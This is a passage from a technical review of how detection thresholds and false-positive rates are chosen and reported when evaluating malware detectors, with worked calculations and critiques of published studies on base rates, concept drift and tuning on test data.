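The volume of checks is a separate problem. Google (2026) reports that its built-in scanner, Play Protect, checks over 350 billion apps a day. At one false alarm per million checks, that would be over 350,000 false alarms a day. Most of these checks must be of the same apps on different phones, so a single mistake about a popular app would cause many of the false alarms.

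### Measures that change with the test mix

The detection rate and the FPR each come from one class of file. If a tester doubles the number of benign apps by adding more of the same kind, the false alarms double too, and the FPR stays where it was. Precision falls, because the true alarms have not doubled. Accuracy and F1 also combine the two classes:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

F1 = 2π × TPR / (π × TPR + π + (1 − π) × FPR)

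Here is the detector at its looser threshold, with a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 1% in every row:

| Malware in the test set | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 62.3% |
| 10% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 99.9% | 94.7% |

As the share of malware rises, accuracy falls and precision and F1 increase. At both ends of the table, a useless program can match the detector on one of these measures. A program that never flags anything is 99.0% accurate when 1% of files are malware, and one that flags every file has an F1 of 94.7% when 90% are.

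Kan and colleagues tested this on real apps. They trained two versions of DREBIN on apps from 2014, one on 10% malware and the other on 90%. They then tested both on apps from 2015 to 2018, raising the share of malware in the test set by discarding benign apps at random. For both versions, the detection rate hardly moved, while precision and F1 rose.

| Version of DREBIN | F1, test set with 10% malware | F1, test set with 90% malware |
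|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10% malware | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Trained on 90% malware | 0.39 | 0.80 |

The ranking reverses, though neither model has changed. F1 depends only on π and the two error rates, so one can estimate both rates from each pair of scores. The version trained on 10% malware detects about 36% of malware with an FPR of 2%, and the version trained on 90% malware detects about 68% with an FPR of 20%. These look like cautious and aggressive settings of much the same detector. A test set that is mostly malware favours the aggressive setting because it contains few benign apps that could trigger false alarms.

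All this holds only if the mix of files within each class stays the same, which random discarding ensures. Adding benign apps from a different market could change the FPR. Axelsson noticed a related weakness in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors commissioned by DARPA, the US military research agency. Detection fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same between training and testing.

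Attacks change the malware class in the same way. If a share a of the malware is attacked, then

detection rate = (1 − a) × rate on clean malware + a × rate on attacked malware

Suppose attackers alter half of the 10,000 malicious apps in the million-app example, and the detector catches 40% of the altered ones. It now catches 4,500 unaltered and 2,000 altered apps, or 6,500 in all. The 9,900 false alarms remain, so precision drops from 47.6% to 39.6%. Reporting only the combined detection rate of 65% hides how much of the loss comes from the attack, and that rate will be wrong if attackers alter any other share of the malicious apps.

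### When most of the queries are attacks

In 2023, Rashid and Such varied the share of attacked files when they tested MalProtect, their defence designed to detect query attacks. They sent each defence at least 1,000 files, of which 10% to 90% were attacked malware. The rest were half benign apps and half clean malware, so malicious files made up 55% to 95% of the queries. They counted an alarm from any of the defences as a malware verdict.

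Rashid and Such report that MalProtect kept its accuracy and F1 above 90% throughout. PRADA and Stateful Detection, two rival defences, also had fairly high and steady accuracy and F1 on the AndroZoo and Windows data, but in some cases their AUC was no better than chance. PRADA's FPR was high on nearly every dataset, and Stateful Detection's was high on the two Android ones. Rashid and Such suggest that PRADA was labelling most queries malicious.

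It is easy to work out how well a defence would do if it flagged every query:

| Attacked files among the queries | Benign files | Accuracy | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 55% | 71.0% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 97.4% | 100% |

At the harshest setting, this defence would beat a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, which would score 90.5% for accuracy and 94.7% for F1.

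Rashid and Such's explanation is probably right for the harsher settings, but it can't fully explain the results. If PRADA had flagged everything, its accuracy would have risen from 55% to 95% as the attacks increased. Instead, its accuracy stayed fairly level on two datasets and fell on DREBIN, so it must have let some malicious files through as well. The FPR at the harshest setting is also imprecise, since 1,000 queries would include only about 50 benign files and each false alarm would move the rate by two points.

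A mix with so much malware is plausible for some services. Kan and colleagues note that malicious files are the majority in some settings, such as downloads of program files, and people may well send a scanning service mainly files they already distrust. But a service with mostly harmless uploads would get almost nothing but false alarms from a defence like PRADA, and only the FPR and AUC indicated this problem.

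### Weighing missed malware against false alarms

An operator who can put a price on each kind of mistake can compare thresholds directly. Let M be the cost of missing a malicious file and A the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per file is

cost = π × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − π) × FPR × A

In the million-app example, moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches 1,000 more malicious apps and adds 8,910 false alarms. The move pays if a miss costs more than 8.9 times as much as a false alarm. The same move at other base rates gives very different answers:

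| Base rate | Extra malware caught per million apps | Extra false alarms | Looser threshold pays if M/A exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,100 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8,910 | 8.9 |
| 0.04% | 40 | 8,996 | 225 |

For any two points on an ROC curve, moving to the one with more false alarms lowers the cost when

gain in TPR / gain in FPR > (1 − π) × A / (π × M)

The left side is the slope of the curve between the two points. When malware is rare or false alarms are very harmful, the right side is large, and only the steep part of the curve near the left edge is worth using. The preferred point moves to the right as malware becomes more common or misses become more harmful.

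An attack can also move the best operating point, because it changes the slope of the ROC curve. In the worked example with ten benign and five malicious apps, each false alarm brings one more detection until the curve levels off, at an FPR of 10% for clean malware and 40% for attacked malware. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, those are the best operating points.

The prices are the weak part of the calculation, because it uses a single M both for malware that empties bank accounts and for malware that does little harm to the phone's owner. Google judged that eight of the ten most common harmful apps in the United States in 2018 were either wanted by their users or did not affect them significantly.

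The formula also gives the first false alarm of the day the same weight as the thousandth. If Axelsson is right about operators, someone who has seen a thousand false alarms will ignore the next real one, so the attack will be missed even though the detector caught it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alarm is too expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

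## Choosing an operating point

Choosing the threshold with the lowest expected cost requires more information than any other selection rule. The operator needs both error rates at every threshold, the base rate, the cost of each kind of error and the share of malware that attackers alter. A wrong estimate of any of these can change the chosen threshold considerably. Most papers use simpler rules, which need less information but rely on unstated assumptions about costs.

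### The default of 0.5

Many classifiers give each file a score between 0 and 1 and, by default, flag any file that scores 0.5 or above. Using this threshold requires no data. It results in the least total harm from errors if the score is an accurate probability that the file is malware, the files in use have the same mix as the training files, and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm.

Ordinary training choices can break the link between score and probability. Malware is often scarce in training data, so developers may give mistakes on malware extra weight. The networks in *DeepTrust* used a weight of 8.5. For a file whose true probability of being malware is p, the score that minimises the weighted training loss is

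s = 8.5p / (8.5p + 1 − p)

This equals 0.5 when p is 1/9.5, or about 10.5%. With a threshold of 0.5, a network that learned this perfectly would flag many files that are probably benign.

A support vector machine's score measures which side of the decision boundary a file is on and how far away it is. The boundary is at 0, so a threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning. Massidda and colleagues nevertheless started with 0.5 in their DREBIN-based pipeline, which missed about a third of the malware at that threshold.

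### The highest F1

To maximise F1, a researcher needs labelled malware and benign files in the proportions expected in use. Maximising F1 also implicitly sets the trade-off between false alarms and detections. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of malicious files and the number of files flagged. Flagging one more file with probability p of being malware adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The rule therefore allows more false alarms per detection when the detector is worse. A detector whose best F1 is 0.9 flags files that are at least 45% likely to be malware, while one whose best F1 is 0.5 flags anything above 25%.

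Massidda and colleagues retuned their pipeline this way. They trained on apps that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between January 2024 and June 2025, chose τ on apps from the next quarter, and tested on 2,063 malicious and 2,697 benign apps from the quarter after that. The last column is estimated from the other figures.

| Threshold τ | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR |
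|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 83.03% | 0.931 | 0.657 | 0.770 | 3.7% |
| −0.215 (highest F1) | 86.53% | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 11.7% |

The new setting catches about 380 more malicious apps and raises about 216 more false alarms. Massidda and colleagues call the loss of precision modest, and on this test set it is, because 43% of the apps are malware. If malware were 10% of the apps and the two error rates stayed the same, F1 would be 0.66 at the old setting and 0.58 at the new one, so choosing by F1 again would give the old setting. If malware were 1% of the apps, the new setting would result in less expected harm only if a miss were more than about 43 times as harmful as a false alarm.

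Massidda and colleagues credit threshold selection alone with a significant share of the improvement, but they also changed the training settings. The default row uses the original DREBIN settings, and the retuned row uses settings from a grid search, including a different regularisation strength, which changes the scale of the scores. They also retrained the model on the training and validation apps together before the test, so they had chosen τ on a slightly different model from the one they tested. Testing the retuned model at 0.5 as well would have separated the effect of τ from that of the other changes.

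The two-threshold variant sends uncertain apps to a sandbox. To set its thresholds, the procedure considers only values that keep F1 at 0.85 or more for both classes on the validation apps, then takes the highest upper threshold and the lowest lower one, at least 0.10 apart. On the test apps, the variant deferred 6.7% (about 319) and classified 89% of the rest correctly.

The two-threshold version was right to defer the apps it did, because the single threshold classified them no better than chance. The single threshold made about 640 errors on the whole test set, while the two-threshold version made about 490 on the apps it decided. The single threshold must have made the other 150 or so errors on the deferred apps, so it got roughly half of them wrong.

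The commercial sandbox ANY.RUN did little better on the deferred apps. Massidda and colleagues submitted 50 malicious and 50 benign apps from this group. With a person operating each app, the sandbox labelled 27 of the malicious apps and 20 of the benign ones malicious, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Counting "suspicious" verdicts as well, it flagged 40 of the malicious apps and 39 of the benign ones. Without a person, it flagged only 11 malicious apps but about 35 benign ones. They conclude that its automated verdicts on benign apps in this group are unreliable. The higher accuracy on the decided apps therefore comes from setting hard cases aside, and most of those cases still need an analyst.

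### The most detection within a false-alarm limit

An operator who can handle a fixed number of false alarms can turn that number into a rate:

FPR limit = false alarms allowed per day / benign files checked per day

*ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for intruders who map a company's network by querying its directory service. Its developers chose the threshold with the highest detection rate on validation data that kept false alarms below an average of one per customer per day. In one round of development, this gave a detection rate of 57% and an FPR of 8%. That FPR would be far too high for an app store, but here it implies that the detector judged, on average, no more than about a dozen harmless items per customer per day.

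For a detector with one score, the benign scores alone determine the threshold τ. Lowering τ never reduces detection, so the best choice is always the lowest τ that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit. Malware scores affect the choice only when researchers are also choosing between models or between combinations of several thresholds.

*Gate AI* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models, selects the threshold combination with the highest F1 among those with an FPR of at most 1%, and applies it to every dataset. It also calculates the threshold that would have given a 1% FPR on each data source separately, and reports how widely these thresholds vary. If they vary widely, the common threshold gives far more false alarms on some sources than on others. Malware researchers could run the same check on apps from different markets.

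Karbab (2026) used a similar rule for Windows malware in *AsmRAG*. AsmRAG splits a program into functions and compares each with a library of functions from known malicious and benign programs. A function's score is the share of its closest matches that are malicious, with closer matches counting for more. AsmRAG flags the function if this score exceeds a first threshold, and flags the file if the share of flagged functions exceeds a second. Karbab tried 48 combinations on validation data and looked for the highest F1 with an FPR below 1% on benign functions. The table gives five of the eight published combinations. The last column gives the FPR on files, estimated from precision and recall by assuming that the validation set has the same mix as the full collection of 24,120 benign and 16,694 malicious programs.

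| Function threshold | File threshold | F1 | Recall | FPR, functions | FPR, files (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.948 | 96.2% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.954 | 95.7% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.70 (selected) | 0.15 | 0.960 | 94.8% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.952 | 92.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.946 | 90.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The limit did not affect the choice, because the selected combination has the highest F1 of all the published ones. The FPR on files can also differ from the 1% measured on functions, because a small program with six functions left after AsmRAG removes library code needs only one flagged function to pass the file threshold of 0.15. An operator who wants an FPR clearly below 1% on files would have to use settings like those in the last row, which detect about four percentage points less malware than the selected combination.

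### The 1% limit in the ELSA-RAMD competition

The 2025 ELSA competition (ELSA-RAMD) admitted detectors to its two adversarial-attack tracks only if they flagged at most 1% of 5,000 benign apps from 2020 to 2022. The organisers then attacked the admitted detectors using 1,250 malicious apps. In the feature-space track, the attacker could see the detector's scores, make unlimited queries and change up to 25, 50 or 100 features per app. The winner was the detector that caught the most malware when the attacker could change up to 100 features.

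The winner, DeepTrust, has several thresholds. It contains a strongly adversarially trained network (SAdvNet), a weakly trained one (wAdvNet) and an anomaly detector trained on benign apps. Its published logic reduces to flagging an app in any of three cases: SAdvNet scores it at 0.78 or more; wAdvNet scores it at 0.5 or more; or SAdvNet scores it at 0.5 or more and the anomaly detector scores it below 0.5. The developers adjusted the thresholds by hand to get under the limit. Sweeping just one of them would cover only some of the operating points the system can reach.

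The table gives results from *DeepTrust*. SecSVM is the hardened classifier by Demontis and colleagues.

| Detector | False alarms in 5,000 | Detection, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 22 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN | 18 | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SAdvNet alone | 85 | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

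DeepTrust detected 249 of the 1,250 apps after 100 changes, and SecSVM, the runner-up, detected 68. The rules allowed 50 false alarms, of which DeepTrust raised 49 and SecSVM fewer than 25. SecSVM would probably have detected more apps with a lower threshold, so part of DeepTrust's lead may come from using more of the allowance. Comparing both at 49 false alarms would show how much.

The comparison with SAdvNet is easier to interpret. SAdvNet alone raised 85 false alarms, which is over the limit. Raising its threshold to meet the limit could only lower its detection rate, which is already below DeepTrust's after 50 or 100 changes. DeepTrust is therefore better against large changes than SAdvNet, its strongest component. After 25 changes, SAdvNet detects slightly more malware, but its extra false alarms may explain that.

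In the problem-space track, where the attacker rewrites real apps without knowing the model or its features, DeepTrust's detection rate fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%. DeepTrust was an unofficial entry, and the best official one detected 35.8%. An attacker who could see the scores reduced detection much more, so the small drop here is probably due in large part to the attacker's lack of knowledge.

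### A percentile of benign scores

Setting τ at the 99th percentile of benign scores should give an FPR of 1%. This requires no malware, which makes it attractive to a defender with no examples of the attack. It does require enough benign files that resemble those the detector will scan.

*Whetstones* (2026), a study of adaptive malware and behavioural detection, shows that a threshold's benign FPR can be far higher than its percentile implies. The 99th-percentile threshold gave an FPR of 6.92% instead of 1%, the 99.5th, which was the one selected, gave 3.79% instead of 0.5%, and the 99.9th gave 0.74% instead of 0.1%. Over the whole sweep, the achieved rate was five to eight times the nominal one. Readers given only the percentile would greatly underestimate the false-alarm rate.

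A percentile can also miss its target by chance, even when the calibration files and the later files come from the same source. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examine the extreme case of intrusion detectors that set τ at the highest score among N benign validation items. If there are no ties, a new benign item is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it scores above all N with probability 1/(N + 1). The size of the validation set therefore fixes the expected FPR. When Moon and colleagues kept only part of one detector's validation data, without retraining the detector or changing its test scores, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

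The same reasoning applies to lower thresholds. With τ at the k-th highest of N benign scores, the expected FPR is k/(N + 1), which is almost exactly 1% for the tenth-highest of 1,000. But a particular set of 1,000 files may contain unusually high or low scores, so the true FPR will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With τ at the hundredth-highest of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

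An operator who must keep the false-positive rate below 1% can allow for sampling error by choosing a stricter τ. With 1,000 calibration files, at most four can cross τ, instead of ten, for the operator to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With fewer than 299 files, no threshold gives that confidence, even if no files cross it. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995 files.

### Tuning on the test files

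All these rules give biased results if researchers use the same files to set the threshold and report results. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list this among ten common pitfalls as "biased parameter selection", and give calibrating thresholds on test data as an example.

Choosing τ on a separate validation set and fixing it before scoring the test files avoids this pitfall. Most of the authors who answered a survey by Arp and colleagues considered the pitfall easy to avoid. But in their review of 30 leading security papers, Arp and colleagues sometimes could not tell whether it was present, because the papers did not describe the tuning. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading their list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

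Tuning on the test set inflates results because the setting that scores best on a particular set of files does so partly by luck. The inflation is small when researchers tune one threshold on many thousands of files. It grows when the files are few or when researchers also choose among training rounds, models and combinations of thresholds. To measure the effect for training rounds, Moon and colleagues trained 160 models in four configurations and saved each model at seven points in training. Choosing the saved version without the test labels, rather than with them, lowered a precision score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.16 to 0.33 on average, but the ranking of the configurations stayed the same.

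They also inspected the released code of nine intrusion detectors and found that four used test labels to select a model or a threshold. One of them, MAGIC, took its threshold from the test precision-recall curve, although its paper describes a threshold based on the benign false-positive rate. A paper's description therefore does not always establish how its authors chose τ.

Choosing a separate threshold for each attack is a worse form of the same mistake, because the defender does not know which attack a file has been through. In the worked example of ten benign and five malicious apps, the original attack leaves the malware with scores of 0.25, 0.40, 0.52, 0.65 and 0.88. An attacker who always makes five changes leaves it with scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.52. A researcher might then pick the τ with the highest F1 for each attack.

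| Malware | Chosen τ | Detection rate | FPR | Detection rate if τ stays at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| First attack | 0.25 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Second attack | 0.15 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The researcher could truthfully report a 100% detection rate on all three sets. A reader who saw the FPR only for clean malware would think the defence nearly perfect. A deployed detector has one threshold, so the operator must either accept false alarms on 60% of benign apps or miss some attacks. The chosen τ falls as the attacks get stronger because, when the detector ranks the files badly, maximising F1 means accepting more false alarms.

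A fair test fixes the detection threshold τ once, before the attacked test files are examined, and leaves the attacker free to adapt to it.

### Thresholds that move during use

Some defences keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, do this for Windows programs. Their system runs a neural network ten times on each file with random parts switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. If this uncertainty exceeds τ, a second model examines simpler features, such as byte counts, and contributes to the verdict. The system updates τ as it runs:

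new τ = old τ + η × (slope of J at the old τ)

J(τ) = robustness − λ × overhead

Here η is the step size (0.01 in the experiments), overhead is the extra computing time, and λ is the weight given to that time. J has no term for false alarms, so the update does not prevent them from rising.

The average ASR was 34.4% with moving thresholds and 38.8% with fixed ones. Moving thresholds also had slightly lower overhead and a clean accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 90.6% for fixed ones. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi do not report an FPR for either version, but they define clean accuracy as the share of benign samples classified correctly, which would make the FPR 9% for the moving version. If they instead measured accuracy on all files, half of them malware, the reported detection rate of 93.0% would imply an FPR of 11%. Either rate would be far too high for most malware scanners.

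The direction of the threshold updates is also unclear. According to the paper, the system raises its thresholds under attack so that more files get the extra examination. But a file gets that examination only when its uncertainty exceeds τ, so raising τ would mean fewer files get it. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to resolve this first.

Robustness is also hard to measure while the system is in use, because it is defined here as the share of attacked files classified correctly, and the correct answers are not available. Overhead is easy to measure, but an attacker can raise it by flooding the system with files that need the extra examination, which may cause the update to reduce the number of files examined.

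Setting τ from live traffic requires no labels, but it lets attackers influence the threshold through the files they upload. Suppose a scanner receives 10,000 files a day and always flags the 100 with the highest scores. If 50 of the files are malicious and all of them rank at the top, the scanner catches every one and raises 50 false alarms. If an attacker uploads 500 malicious files the next day, it can catch at most 100 of them, however well it ranks them. Moon and colleagues found that one intrusion detector, Orthrus, replaces its validation threshold with one based on unlabelled test scores. They distinguish this from using test labels to select a threshold, but the threshold still depends on which inputs arrive together.

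A defence with a moving threshold τ has no single operating point, so its evaluation should report τ over time and the FPR on a fixed set of benign files at each value. An average FPR could hide an hour in which the system flagged a fifth of benign files.

### How precisely a low rate can be known

Even a threshold chosen correctly has an FPR that researchers can only estimate from a limited number of test files. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the count. For x false alarms among n benign files, the limits of a 95% interval are the rates at which

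- x or more false alarms would occur with probability 2.5% (lower limit)
- x or fewer would occur with probability 2.5% (upper limit)

Li and colleagues used 42,333 benign apps with DREBIN, and their benign test set was about a fifth of these, or roughly 8,467 apps. If a detector flags 8 of them, the FPR is 0.09%, with an interval from 0.04% to 0.19%. If this is reported as "about 0.1%", the true rate could well be half or twice that.

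With no false alarms there is only an upper limit to find. The probability of seeing none in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true FPR. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Rashid and Such used 5,560 benign apps with DREBIN and kept 20% of them (1,112) for testing. A test set of this size is too small to support a claim of a 0.1% FPR, because a detector with no false alarms on it could still have a true FPR of up to 0.27%, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce 2,700 false alarms on a million benign apps.

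| Count | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 false alarms in 8,467 benign files | 0.09% | 0.04% to 0.19% |
| 0 false alarms in 1,112 benign files | 0% | up to 0.27% (one-sided) |
| 49 false alarms in 5,000 benign files | 0.98% | 0.73% to 1.29% |
| 23 evasions in 229 attacked files | 10.0% | 6.5% to 14.7% |

DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms in the ELSA competition. That met the competition's 1% limit, which applied to the count, but its true false-positive rate (FPR) on similar apps could be above 1%. With x false alarms, the confidence interval extends roughly 2/√x of the measured rate on either side, so 100 false alarms fix the rate to within about 20%. Getting 100 false alarms takes about 100,000 benign files at an FPR of 0.1%, and a million at 0.01%.

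There are usually fewer attacked files than benign ones, because each attacked file takes effort to make. Rashid and Such attacked 229 malicious apps from DREBIN. If 23 of them evaded a defence, the evasion rate would be 10%, with a confidence interval from 6.5% to 14.7%. Even if none did, the true rate could be as high as 1.3%.

One defence may be better than another even if their intervals overlap. Suppose 23 of the 229 files evade defence A and 35 evade defence B, whose interval runs from 10.9% to 20.6%. If both were tested on the same files, we can ignore those that evade both or neither. Say 17 evade both, leaving 6 that evade only A and 18 that evade only B. If the defences were equally good, each of these 24 files would be as likely to evade A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 18 would occur only about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that A is better.

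These calculations assume that the files are independent draws from the population of interest. Apps from one developer often share code, so a single mistake about a common library can cause dozens of false alarms, which makes the interval too narrow. The interval is also invalid if researchers chose τ on the same files. For example, if they set τ to flag exactly 10 of 1,000 test files, the 1% rate is a result of their choice and doesn't estimate the rate on new files.

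## Whether the threshold holds on later data

A threshold's nominal FPR is the rate its developer intended, and its achieved FPR is the rate it gives on the test files or in use. If the calibration files and the later files come from the same source, the two rates differ only by chance. But apps change over time, which researchers call concept drift, and so do the models that score them. Either change can move the achieved FPR much further from the nominal FPR than chance does.

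### How a threshold goes out of date

Benign apps change as their developers add functions. In DREBIN, the permission to read the phone's state has a weight of 0.50. If a popular advertising library started to request that permission, every benign app containing the library would score 0.50 higher, and some would cross a threshold they used to stay below. New kinds of software also appear. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, point to the thousands of companies whose new programs differ from those in the training data.

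Attackers write new malware families and disguise old ones. If the detector gives these samples lower scores, the detection rate falls but the false-positive rate stays the same, so an operator who watches only the number of false alarms won't notice the drop.

Retraining changes the scores of both malicious and benign files. Even if the new model ranks the files as the old one did, it may score them on a different scale, and the old threshold would then flag a different number of them.

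Suppose a detector scores 1,000 benign and 100 malicious apps, and its developer sets the threshold τ at 0.40 because ten of the benign apps score at least that high. A year later, benign apps score 0.10 higher, while malware scores the same as before.

| Threshold τ | FPR, calibration year | FPR, a year later | Detection rate, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 96% |
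| 0.50 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 94% |

If τ stays at the old threshold of 0.40, false alarms rise from 10 to 40 per thousand benign apps. The ROC curve hardly changes, however. At an FPR of 1%, the detection rate falls from 96% to 95%, and it also falls by one point at FPRs of 0.4% and 4%. A researcher who read the later curve at an FPR of 1% might therefore conclude that the detector had aged well, even though an operator still using the old threshold would face four times as many false alarms.

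Retraining can cause the same problem without changing the ROC curve. If a new model gave each file the square root of its old score, the ranking would be identical, but a file that used to score 0.16 would score 0.40. With τ still at 0.40, the detector would flag at least 12% of the benign apps from the calibration year, since 12% of them had scored 0.20 or more.

### TESSERACT's conditions

A test can reveal these shifts only if it respects the order in which the files appeared. In TESSERACT, Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a time-aware test:

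- Every training file must be older than every test file. A random split breaks this rule and lets the model learn from apps newer than the ones it has to classify.
- Within each test period, the benign and malicious files must come from the same span of time. Otherwise a model can do well by telling old files from new ones. BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs, needs care here because its malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020 but its benign programs go back to 2007.
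- The share of malware in the test set must match the share that the detector would meet in use, since precision and F1 depend on it.

For a fair test, the files used to set the threshold should also be older than the test files. In a random split, both come from the same months, so the achieved FPR is almost guaranteed to be close to the nominal one.

### ADD on a time-aware and a random split

The earlier ADD results came from a time-aware split, in which the test apps were newer than the apps used to set the threshold. He and colleagues also tried a random split of the same 151,637 apps, about a tenth of them malware, in a ratio of about 6:3:1 for training, calibration and testing.

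The table shows the results against the AdvDroidZero attack at a nominal TNIR of 1%. TNIR is the share of true negatives that ADD turns into alarms.

| Base detector | Achieved TNIR, time-aware | Achieved TNIR, random | Successful attacks stopped, time-aware | Successful attacks stopped, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 1.01% | 1.06% | 80.49% | 86.74% |
| Drebin-DL | 0.38% | 0.91% | 63.66% | 89.52% |
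| APIGraph | 0.29% | 1.01% | 59.70% | 82.12% |
| MaMaDroid | 1.84% | 1.40% | 83.82% | 93.38% |

ADD looks much worse on the time-aware split, by 26 points with Drebin-DL and 22 with APIGraph. He et al. attribute the difference to concept drift, since ADD's networks learned from older apps. But the thresholds also became stricter. With APIGraph, ADD flagged only 0.29% of the later true negatives, less than a third of the rate on the random split. Drift lowered the benign scores in this case, so it reduced false alarms and let more attacks through.

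Drebin gives the cleanest comparison because its achieved false-positive rates are nearly the same on the two splits. The gap in detection is only six points there. With MaMaDroid, ADD stopped fewer attacks on the time-aware split even though its threshold was looser, so the networks must have separated attacked apps from benign ones less well on that split.

The results at a nominal 5% suggest that both effects are real. The achieved rates for Drebin-DL were 4.89% and 4.98%, close enough to compare the two splits directly. ADD stopped 94.77% of the successful attacks on the time-aware split and 97.52% on the random one. The share that got past ADD was about twice as high on the later apps, but the difference was under three points instead of 26. A threshold for 1% depends on far fewer benign scores than a threshold for 5%, and it held up much worse here.

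Drift can't explain MaMaDroid's 1.40% on the random split, because that test has none. With roughly 13,600 benign test apps, chance would usually keep the rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. He and colleagues used the version of ADD built for Drebin. They had set its threshold on apps that Drebin labelled benign, but applied it to apps that MaMaDroid labelled benign. Changing the model in front of a secondary detector can shift the false-positive rate even if the apps stay the same.

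He and colleagues also tested ADD on malware from 2022, which they had altered so that fewer of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. With the Drebin version at the time-aware 1% setting, ADD caught 59.94% of these files, compared with 85.22% of similarly altered malware from 2018. The 2022 collection contains no benign apps, so the test cannot measure the old threshold's false-alarm rate on apps from that year. If benign scores had risen by then, the threshold would have produced more false alarms than the 1% setting was meant to allow.

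### A nominal 1% that came out at 6.92%

The 99th-percentile threshold in *Whetstones* gave a benign FPR of 6.92%, but drift is probably not the reason. The detector describes each event on a computer by eight fields, such as the process name, the parent process and the time since the previous event. Each field has its own threshold, set at the chosen percentile of that field's benign scores, and the detector flags an event if any field's score is above its threshold.

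Each field therefore gets its own 1% chance of a false alarm. If the fields were independent, the share of benign events flagged would be

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%

The same calculation comes close to the measured rate at the stricter settings too.

| Percentile for each field | Expected FPR if fields are independent | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 33.7% | 26.89% |
| 97th | 21.6% | 16.37% |
| 99th | 7.7% | 6.92% |
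| 99.5th | 3.9% | 3.79% |
| 99.9th | 0.80% | 0.74% |
| 99.95th | 0.40% | 0.37% |

The measured rates are somewhat lower, which would happen if an unusual event tends to be unusual in several fields at once. Each field's threshold would have to be near the 99.87th percentile to get about 1% overall. A safer method is to give each event one combined score, such as its largest excess over the field thresholds, and set a single threshold at a percentile of that score. Any defence with several thresholds needs the same care, because its FPR is measured on the final verdict rather than on any one threshold.

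*Whetstones* also contains a better example of drift, from a public dataset of activity on Windows computers. The detector was trained on one day of normal activity from 12 computers, with the threshold set at the 99.5th percentile. The FPR was 0.00% on other benign activity from the same period. About a week later, the threshold was unusable, with an FPR of 23–24% on the first day of testing, 7–8% on the second and 5% on the third. These rates fell each day, so age alone can't explain them, and differences between the computers may have contributed. Activity logs probably also change faster than apps do.

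### SEED at fixed false-positive rates

SEED is a malware detector that its developers update every month, with an analyst labelling a small number of new files each time. Amalapuram and colleagues compared it with two other detectors, CADE and HCL, on Android apps from the AndroZoo and APIGraph datasets and on Windows programs from BODMAS. They tracked the detection rate from one period to the next at false-positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

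On AndroZoo, SEED and CADE both had high detection rates at a false-positive rate of 10%. At 1% and 0.1%, SEED kept a higher detection rate than CADE for more of the sequence. On BODMAS, HCL fluctuated more than SEED at those two lower rates. The differences on APIGraph were small.

In describing this test, Amalapuram and colleagues do not say whether they set the thresholds before or after seeing each period's files. They probably set them afterwards, since a threshold chosen in advance would not give exactly 1% month after month. If so, the results show what an operator could detect by recalibrating the threshold perfectly every month. They help show whether the detector still ranks new malware above new benign files, but not whether last month's threshold still works.

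The monthly test sets are also small for the strictest setting, an FPR of 0.1%. The AndroZoo set has about 100,000 apps over 36 months, with a quarter of each month's apps kept for testing. If the apps are spread evenly, that is about 620 benign and 70 malicious test apps a month. An FPR of 0.1% is then about 0.6 false alarms a month, so even one would exceed the limit. Each malicious app moves the detection rate by about 1.4 points, so some of the variation between months is probably chance.

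### Recalibrating, rejecting or retraining

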